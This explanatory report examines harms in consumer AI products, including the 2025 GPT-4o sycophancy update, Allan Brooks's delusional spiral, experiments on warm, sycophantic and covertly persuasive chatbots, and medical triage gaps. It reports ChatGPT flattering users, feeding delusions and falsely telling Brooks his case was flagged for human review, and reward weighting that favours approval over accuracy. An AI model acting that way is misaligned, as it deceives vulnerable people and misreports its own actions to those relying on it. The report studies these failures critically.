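# Harms that arise in consumer AI products: false trust, exposed vulnerabilities and missing human help

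## What a product adds to a model, and the four harms in question

Consumer AI products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let members of the public talk to an AI system about anything from homework to debt. Each has a model at its centre, the trained system that produces the text. A company builds the deployed product, the service people open on their phones, around this model. Some of the harm these products do comes mainly from the model, as when it makes up a fact. Other harm depends more on how the company built the service and who is using it. In December 2025, two World Economic Forum staff members named four of these context-dependent harms: a persuasive tone that wins trust the answers don't deserve, default settings that steer people into risky behaviour, personalisation that reveals what makes someone vulnerable, and the lack of timely human help.

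### One message, several layers

The difference between model and product already matters in law. Under recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, a model is a component that needs others, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The exact boundary is hard to draw. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, addresses this problem because lawmakers want to place different duties on model providers and system providers.

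Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How can I lose five kilos in six weeks?" The details vary by product, but Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes enough about its own to trace what happens to the message.

The company puts a long set of instructions, called a system prompt, in front of the user's message, and most users never see it. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German-language page with the instructions in English, Anthropic asks for a warm tone. It also rules out precise diet or exercise guidance, including numbers, targets and step-by-step plans, once a user shows signs of disordered eating. That rule helps only if the model picks up the signs, and a bare question about five kilos contains hardly any.

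These instructions can change while the model stays the same. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a history of them (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic revised the instructions for one model, Opus 4, twice without giving it a new version number. Willison noted in April 2026 that the rule on disordered eating was new. In the September prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also dropped some rules meant to discourage dependence, such as one against inviting the user to keep talking. It may have moved them into the model's training or into the instructions it doesn't publish, so the deletion alone doesn't prove that the product behaves differently.

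The next feature, memory, stores information from earlier conversations and supplies it in later ones. If the sender mentioned an eating disorder in the spring, memory could supply that fact alongside the question in the autumn, and the model could then apply the rule about numbers. This probably wouldn't happen under the defaults in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), because memory is on for consumer accounts but excludes health and beliefs unless the user opts in. That default is sensible for privacy, but in this case it would withhold the fact that would have made the answer safer.

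While the conversation runs, other programs scan it. A classifier sorts messages into categories, such as those that show signs of self-harm and those that don't. *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm on Claude.ai, which brings up a banner with helplines when it fires. A classifier can also trigger a reminder to the model. Monitoring can also change which model answers. Anthropic redirects some queries, on topics such as cybersecurity, from the model the user picked to another one. The question about five kilos would probably set off none of this. When a classifier misses a person in trouble, that person depends on the model's own judgement. A classifier that fires too readily will also show crisis banners to people who don't need them, such as a novelist writing about suicide.

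A product's designers decide what appears on the screen alongside the model's reply and which settings are on by default. For example, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes nudges to take a break during very long ChatGPT sessions. Anthropic offers break reminders as an optional setting, so a person who never opens the settings menu gets reminders only from ChatGPT.

The last layer is people. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, the banner on Claude directs users to trained staff they can reach by phone, text or chat, or to a short written plan for getting through dangerous moments. Either way, the user has to take the next step. Anthropic also has internal procedures for concerns raised in other ways, such as by another user's report. OpenAI sends human reviewers conversations in which someone plans to hurt others. The industry has no common standard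 for these measures. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that develops guidance for the industry, notes that chatbot products detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways, though many people rely on them as their main or only mental health support.

### The World Economic Forum article

Callegari and Kingery, in *Why building trust and literacy in AI is essential for digital safety*, complain that most of the conversation about AI safety since the launch of ChatGPT (which they date to November 2023, though it was November 2022) has been about models' architecture, training data and theoretical failures. They want attention to shift to the products people use, and they name the four harms in question.

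Most of the article is about remedies. It recommends that products label AI-generated text and show how uncertain it is. Designers should make chatbots seem less human, collect less private data by default, personalise cautiously on sensitive subjects, and bring in a person quickly for crisis, clinical or legal questions. Companies should test for harms that arise in interaction, limit the reuse of sensitive inputs, and publish their threat models and their plans for fixing problems. Regulators should require independent audits and a way for users to seek redress. The article also calls for networks that share information about incidents across companies and borders. Schools, libraries and workplaces would teach people when not to trust AI and draw up "escalation maps" that link users to trusted professionals.

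Callegari and Kingery's short policy article is more useful as an agenda than as evidence. They don't define the four harms, rank them, or say how common they are. They write that early guidance suggests labels reduce overreliance (acting on an AI's output when it is wrong or needed checking), but they don't name the guidance.

The complaint about models did have a basis. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined generative AI research that five leading companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. Companies have since made some progress. One of Anthropic's safety reports, for example, has sections on self-harm and disordered eating. But Anthropic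 ran the suicide and self-harm tests described in its post on well-being without the system prompt, to get a clearer view of the model's own tendencies. That is a reasonable aim, but Claude.ai users never use the model without a system prompt. Even so, the results varied with the situation. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, and in 86% of longer conversations.

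Testing models by themselves can give a misleading comparison between them. *ChatBench* (2025) compared how models perform alone and when people use them. The gap between GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b was 25 percentage points when the models were tested alone, but 5 points in one of the conditions with real users.

### Working definitions of the four harms

False trust is trust in a system's competence, care or confidentiality beyond what the system warrants. The first harm is whatever follows when a product's warm, fluent or confident tone produces such trust. In one example from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a simulated user who felt unheard by their sister pressed Gemini 3.7 Flash on whether it understood them better. The model disclosed that it lacked human empathy but still described itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".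 Reducing warmth can make a model push back too much. When Anthropic gave its models old conversations that might already have gone wrong through flattery, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributes the difference to training Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive.

A default is the setting or behaviour a user gets without choosing anything. It counts as harmful when it leads to damage that a different default would have prevented or reduced. Defaults are compared with their alternatives because every product has them and none is neutral.

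Personalisation means adapting answers, tone or advertising to what a product has stored or inferred about a user. It does harm when it collects, reveals or exploits a vulnerability, which is a trait or circumstance, such as illness, grief or debt, that makes a person easier to hurt. Such harm predates chatbots. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) cites interviews in which people with a history of disordered eating described weight-loss advertisements that seemed to follow them around the internet. For some, the advertisements brought back fixations they had begun to leave behind.

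An escalation gap is a failure at any step between a user needing human help and a person responding. The product may miss the need, detect it and do nothing, show a phone number to someone who won't call, or pass the case to a staff member who doesn't read it until after the weekend. The trouble usually has another cause, but the gap removes a chance to stop it.

### The fixed-model test

A harm is context-dependent when its occurrence or severity depends on who uses the product, what they use it for, and how the product is designed. The test is to keep the model fixed, change the user or the design, and see whether the harm changes. Nearly every harm will change a little, so context-dependence is a matter of degree.

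Two people could send the earlier question about losing five kilos. One is a lightweight rower with a coach, a team doctor and a race in six weeks. The other has anorexia and hasn't mentioned it. Both get the same reply: a daily calorie target, a list of foods to cut, and advice to weigh themselves every morning. For the rower this is ordinary advice that at worst means a month of hunger. The person with anorexia may try to eat even less than the target, and the daily weighing may worsen the illness. Because the replies are identical, the difference in harm can't come from the model.

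A different product design could make the same model less dangerous for the second person. If the product's memory held the diagnosis and its instructions ruled out numbers for anyone with an eating disorder, the reply would leave out the target and suggest people to talk to. But if everyone got that cautious reply, the rower would get nothing useful.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to the first half of this test. The researchers collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had another AI model rate each answer twice, first without information about the user and then with a user profile. For highly vulnerable users, the profile lowered the rating from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). When the questions included up to five personal facts, so that the models could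 adapt their answers, the rating rose only from 3 to almost 4. No human experts checked the AI judge's ratings, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

In real products the answer can change with the user too. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) put 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum to three open-weight models, either alone or with short descriptions of the person asking. Mentioning an eating disorder raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points out of 100. Answers to users with a low body mass index (weight relative to height) scored about 15 points higher than answers to heavier users on two models, and 25 points higher on the third. The gaps by gender and race were mostly under five points, in favour of women and white users.

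Wang and colleagues think this reflects the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women. Very low weight is also a medical warning sign, so some extra caution there is right. But heavier users got worse answers to identical questions, which came from a community where any of them should have raised concern. The judge was again an AI model. One clinician checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 74% of them. Where they differed, the model more often rated the risk too low.

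*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger et al., 2026) separates what users disclose about themselves from what they ask for, as in "I have anorexia. Can I eat butter?" A clinician on the team reviewed 268 answers and marked as unsafe up to about 30% of those to neutral requests and 68.2% of those in risky contexts. The three models tested were small and already dated, so these rates are a poor guide to today's leading products.

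One real example of a design change is Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. Tessa originally gave only prewritten replies. According to the charity, the technology supplier replaced these with a generative model without telling it, and Tessa began giving weight-loss advice to people with eating disorders. The charity shut Tessa down after an outcry in 2023. The example is imperfect because the model wasn't held constant (the supplier added one where there had been none), but the users and the service's purpose stayed the same.

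### Risk and misuse

The experiments above measured risk, the prospect of damage, rather than harm, which is damage that has happened to someone. None recorded an injury. The judge in Kempermann and colleagues' study assessed risk in the usual way, from how likely the damage is and how severe it would be. The rower's risk is low on both counts. The person with anorexia faces a higher likelihood of damage and a much worse outcome, but may still come to no harm that day because a friend rings or the reply goes unread.

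The four harms here differ from deliberate misuse because the user usually asks in good faith and the company may well mean to help. In deliberate misuse, somebody intends the damage, and much of the defence consists in stopping that person. Inman Grant, Sullivan and colleagues, including Callegari, relay a warning about such misuse in *Building safer systems for a changing digital future*, a later World Economic Forum article. It concerns criminals who use deepfake video, synthetic voices and chatbots to impersonate trusted people and defraud victims. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies' occasional disclosures about risk dealt almost exclusively with deliberate misuse.

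The distinction is less clear when users lie. In some of the prompts that Pucci and colleagues wrote, the sender claims medical authority or asks for a very low-calorie meal plan on behalf of "a friend" with bulimia. Someone who does this to get the plan for themselves is deceiving the product, but they are also the person harmed, so the case belongs with the context-dependent harms.

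## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users, and what one user experienced

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made this tendency so strong that the company withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of what went wrong. OpenAI was writing about its own failure, but the account is fairly candid about the decisions that look worst.

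The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew it had a problem. That night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### How the update got through

Updates to GPT-4o usually combined many small training changes that staff had tested separately. The 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they made the model sycophantic, and that memory made the problem worse in some cases.

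OpenAI singles out the change to user feedback. Late in training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reward correct answers, and others reward safe ones. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

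Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the staff who chat with each new model before release said it felt slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had not added a test for it to the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch covered mainly harm by malicious users, so a model that was bad for well-meaning users could pass.

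OpenAI released the update on the strength of its numbers, despite its testers' unease, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". The decision must have been hard at the time, since a few people's vague impressions are weak grounds for cancelling a release. But someone might have noticed a flaw in the numbers. The trial with users counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in the trial for the same reason it had done well in training.

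### Why training for approval produces agreement

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they plan to quit their job and put their savings into a restaurant. One reply praises their courage, and another points out that the savings will run out in four months. The person can tell immediately which reply is nicer to read but may need a year to find out which was right, and they rate the reply long before then. Over millions of such ratings, pleasant answers get more approval than their accuracy deserves.

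The training process has no information about why a user clicked. It reinforces whatever the well-rated answers had in common, and agreement with the user is common to them across all sorts of subjects. Agreeing is also easier than being right, since it only requires reading the user's message, while being right about the restaurant requires knowing something about rents and margins.

What keeps this in check is the rest of the reward. Imagine that the total score is a weighted average of two signals, quality and approval, and that *w* is the weight on approval:

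total = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the candid reply about the restaurant scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.3, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A modest shift in the weights can therefore reverse which reply is preferred, and training then reinforces the new preference again and again. Something like this may be why several changes that looked harmless separately produced such a different model.

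Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings wouldn't eliminate sycophancy, because companies also train preference models to predict which of two answers a person would choose. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which these models often rated a well-written sycophantic answer that confirmed a misconception above a more accurate one. According to the Associated Press (2026), Anthropic concluded that sycophancy is a general behaviour of AI assistants and that human preferences are probably part of the cause.

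OpenAI said in its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help somewhat, since the would-be restaurant owner might rate the advice differently after a year, if they are still using the product. But a person can also stay absorbed for weeks in a conversation that is harming them.

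### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian small-business owner, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new form of mathematics, powerful enough to take down the internet. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Over 21 days, that averages about 14 hours a day.

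Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety, obtained the transcript and analysed it with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the National Security Agency about holes in the internet's security. It told him that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die.

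OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update by the time Brooks was talking to GPT-4o, so the update can't explain what happened to him. The rollback was meant to restore more balanced answers, and it removed a sudden increase in sycophancy, but GPT-4o still agreed with Brooks for three weeks that he was saving the world.

Adler also measured the agreement by running the transcript through some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 for studying emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, reports the results for a sample of 200 messages, a small part of the conversation. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. The repeated affirmations are more worrying than the agreement, which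 is also common when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet. Scores like these would at least have been a good reason for someone at OpenAI to read the conversation.

It's unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers at the time. Adler told Nolan that the company had tools that could detect the problem but hadn't connected them to the rest of its safety system.

Brooks eventually broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about this immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When Brooks asked whether that was true, it claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

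None of this was true. ChatGPT had no way to start a human review, and it couldn't see whether any automatic flag existed. Adler found the claims so convincing that he wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had added the feature since he left. It hadn't. An ordinary user would have had little chance of working out that the claims were false.

The false promise was probably sycophancy again, since the most agreeable answer to someone who demands a report is that the report is on its way. This kind of false trust is particularly harmful because a person who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* shows Brooks pressing the chatbot to prove that it was reporting itself. He was sceptical enough to contact OpenAI's support team directly.

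Brooks wrote to OpenAI that the experience had done him serious psychological harm, and offered to share the transcripts. After some automated messages, OpenAI replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the company's safety or legal team. OpenAI then replied that chatbots sometimes make things up and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, with files of excerpts, and still got no sign that anyone had taken in the details.

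Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, because it receives an enormous number of messages and many support staff aren't equipped to deal with someone in crisis. To prevent the false promises, he suggests that the company give the model an up-to-date list of what the product can do and regularly test whether the model describes its own abilities honestly. This would be much cheaper than hiring more people.

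### What the case can't show about psychosis

Journalists often call episodes like this one "AI psychosis", but McGill University points out in an article that this isn't a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations, and it existed long before chatbots.

The transcript records what ChatGPT wrote, including how consistently it agreed and what it promised, so it is good evidence of how the product behaved. It is much weaker evidence of why Brooks came to believe what he did, because nobody knows what he would have believed during those three weeks with a less agreeable chatbot, or with none.

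Many people would become psychotic while using ChatGPT even if it had no effect on them. Columbia Magazine reports that more than a million people a year develop schizophrenia or a related disorder. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in the autumn of 2025, according to an article from Santa Clara University. If they fell ill at the same rate as everyone else in the world, about 100,000 of them would do so each year. When Nolan wrote about Brooks, researchers had counted at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals after long chatbot conversations. That count doesn't show whether the chatbots caused the delusions or the timing was a coincidence. The delusions may also have led to the long conversations, since someone close to a breakdown may start using a chatbot far more.

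The researchers in the Columbia article have no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect the reported breakdowns involved people who were already close to serious mental illness. Brooks doesn't obviously fit that description, although a person with no history of mental illness can still be vulnerable to it.

More plausibly, a chatbot can make an existing problem worse. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that he had met a conscious being inside OpenAI's software and that the company had murdered it. On the day he told ChatGPT that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him, its early replies seemed to encourage his anger. Its safety filters then activated, and it urged him to get help. Police shot and killed him later that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

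Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot's tendency to agree and a person's inclination to seek confirmation strengthen each other. The person states a belief with more confidence, the chatbot adopts the new version, and meanwhile the person sees less of people who might object. Their computer simulations show that this loop is possible, but can't show how often it happens to real people.

Whether ChatGPT started a delusion or only fed one matters less for judging the product, because a company can still reduce the damage by making a chatbot that doesn't feed delusions.

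### Experiments on warm and sycophantic chatbots

Unlike a single user's case, experiments can isolate the effect of a chatbot's manner, but most measure smaller effects over a much shorter time.

The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the result. They then asked the warm and original versions the same factual and medical questions. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, and to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

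Extra training can itself damage a model, so the researchers also trained two of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same conversations. Those did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, so the warmth itself seems to be the problem. Instructing two models to be warm, without retraining them, caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy. The models are now old, and the exact figures may not hold for newer ones, but the experiment shows how a company could make its product less accurate by adding a few friendly lines to the system prompt.

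Sycophancy also changes what people intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models' answers endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models' answers contradicted that verdict 51% of the time.

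The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who got a sycophantic version ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right than those who got a less agreeable one, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among 804 people who judged hypothetical disputes. In both experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show how many people later apologised.

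*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) found a similar pattern of misplaced trust. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could move belief substantially in either direction, but people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot more informative and reported more trust in AI. The researchers had allowed the models to lie. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly reduced the effect, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

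Longer studies are rare. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, one of which followed people for three weeks. Sycophantic chatbots consistently made these people feel good in the moment, but the participants did not become more intellectually humble or feel closer to the people in their lives, as they might have after similar support from a friend. The researchers worry that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes friends and family seem like hard work.

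Warning people is a popular remedy, and Callegari and Kingery's article, for instance, recommends labels. However, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot, but it still influenced them.

### Evidence that people can cope with some flattery

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether sycophantic advice always pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning. The study had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking it over with a chatbot.

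The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who started with opposite leanings ended up closer together than those who decided alone, by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread). Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the gap to widen. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chatbot.

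This is probably because the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so their results show that a sycophantic adviser is worse than a franker one, but not whether it is worse than having no adviser. The topics also differ, and a person deciding how to split an investment may welcome a fact that contradicts their view more readily than a person who is angry with their sister.

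The two studies also reached seemingly conflicting results about what people want, which makes sense if people like roughly the amount of sycophancy they are used to. Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary commercial levels of sycophancy with something franker, and participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary levels with something more flattering, and participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports this explanation. Its participants rated an objective chatbot lower for respect and satisfaction than an ordinary one, but didn't rate the ordinary one significantly differently from two sycophantic versions.

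If that is right, companies have little commercial reason to make their chatbots much more flattering, and some reason not to make them franker. The April update is a partial exception, since the people who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Perhaps they hadn't used it long enough to tire of the flattery.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Nearly all of these experiments steer people into a conversation about the subject under study, but people may never have that conversation in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service to find out how much this matters, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. After giving everyone a month to get used to the service, they randomly assigned 3,160 registered American voters to different versions of it.

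For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot over the same period and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

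Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even though the researchers added a news story and some suggested topics partway through to get people talking about economics. Even after adjusting for exposure, however, the researchers estimated an effect only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably a weak argument. The covert passages had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

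People also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as the ordinary one.

This is reassuring for anyone who fears that a company could quietly change millions of people's politics with a line in a system prompt. But it comes from one study of one low-profile issue, with deliberately restrained instructions and participants who knew they were in an experiment, so a determined company might be more persuasive. Velez and colleagues also point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

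The study is less reassuring about cases like Brooks's, because his situation had more in common with the open conversation, where the chatbot was very persuasive. ChatGPT encouraged Brooks for 300 hours in the direction he was already going, on a subject that had taken over his life, whereas the covert chatbot briefly argued against people's views on something most of them hardly ever raised.

### What OpenAI changed, and how current models measure

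After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user ratings look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to the impressions of staff who try out new models. It also planned early trials with volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce small updates and their known limitations. If OpenAI had followed the first of these rules in April, the testers' unease could have stopped the update.

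By October 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5, which OpenAI said was less sycophantic. Zeff reports that ChatGPT could also send sensitive questions to safer models. When Nolan asked about Brooks, OpenAI said it had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help.

Outsiders have found it hard to check how well this worked. OpenAI published figures on its mental health safeguards that October, but Georgetown Law criticised it for not describing in detail how it had identified problematic conversations. OpenAI also warned that future figures might not be comparable with these. Adler has complained more generally that AI companies tend to publish the analyses that make them look good.

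Some independent evidence on more recent models comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. They found no sign that sycophancy was rising. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their main experiment, so the typical chatbot still favours the user's side quite heavily. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its latest models were its least sycophantic so far.

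A test of a chatbot's first replies is a poor guide to how it will behave in the third week of a conversation. Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that the mental health risk of chatbot use develops over time and that tests should reflect the harms clinicians now see. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) partly meets this need. It reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and compares the chat products people use with the models researchers normally test through direct access. Twenty turns is still very short compared with Brooks's million words, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can get worse as a chat goes on.

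## Medical advice: why a capable model can still mislead the person using it

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots with questions about symptoms, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to seek care. A chatbot can harm these people without flattering them, because they can come away with the wrong answer even when the model is capable of giving the right one.

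The clearest demonstration comes from an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, which one of the researchers describes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*. The team gave members of the public brief descriptions of common medical situations, then randomly assigned them to use either one of three widely available chatbots or whatever sources they would normally use at home.

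*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports figures from a study with 1,298 participants. The models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. On the comparison with people's usual sources, the Gavi article states in its title that the chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself.

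Both tests used the same models, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain a gap of 60 percentage points. Something went wrong in the interaction between the model and the person. But the participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or less carefully out of fear.

### Where the information gets lost

Before anyone can diagnose a problem, someone has to turn a vague worry into a usable description. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the distance between the worry and the description the "preformulation gap". Medical exam questions skip this stage because the question writer has already decided which facts matter.

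A man might ask a chatbot, "My stomach has been bad since last night. Could it be the curry?" He doesn't mention that the pain has moved to the lower right of his abdomen, because he doesn't know that this can be a sign of appendicitis. A doctor would ask where it hurts, but a chatbot that only answers his question will tell him about food poisoning. Everything it tells him may be true and still mislead him about his own case.

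How he phrases the message probably matters much less. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports 115,200 calls to eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, in which the patient's way of speaking didn't change the diagnosis. But every message gave the patient's sex, age band, main complaint and history of the illness, along with the hospital department and type of visit. The newest models can evidently handle plain speech when they have the facts, but this test can't show how well they do when the patient leaves out the important one.

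The answer can also be hard to use. *CARE-Bench* describes replies that respond to vague questions with a mix of self-care advice, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. Each part may be medically sound, but the reader has to work out which part applies. Someone who then reports weakness on one side of the body needs emergency care, while someone who had only skipped a meal and recovered quickly may need just a little self-care advice. The paper suggests that the best first reply is often a targeted question with a brief safety warning, which is shorter than what many chatbots produce.

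Finally, the person has to judge the answer. In an experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three similarly and favourably. For ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Ten laypeople, mostly young European women, are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is plausible because a thorough answer contains more that a reader could misunderstand.

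None of these losses needs to be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users mention the decisive fact 70% of the time, that the reply then makes the right action clear 70% of the time, and that users take the right point from a clear reply 70% of the time. Even a model that never makes a medical mistake would then help only about a third of them:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

Improving the model's medical knowledge wouldn't raise this figure at all. Getting it to ask where the pain is might.

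### ChatGPT Health and the asthma patient

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai were testing its triage, its advice on how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes 30 main scenarios, each written with and without measurements such as blood tests. The researchers made 16 variants of each version by changing details such as the patient's race and gender, which gave 960 responses. Each time, the product had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

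The headline result was that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), but those responses covered only two scenarios. It underestimated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a separate set of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* quotes the lead author, Ashwin Ramaswamy, making the same distinction between textbook cases and ones where the danger is less obvious.

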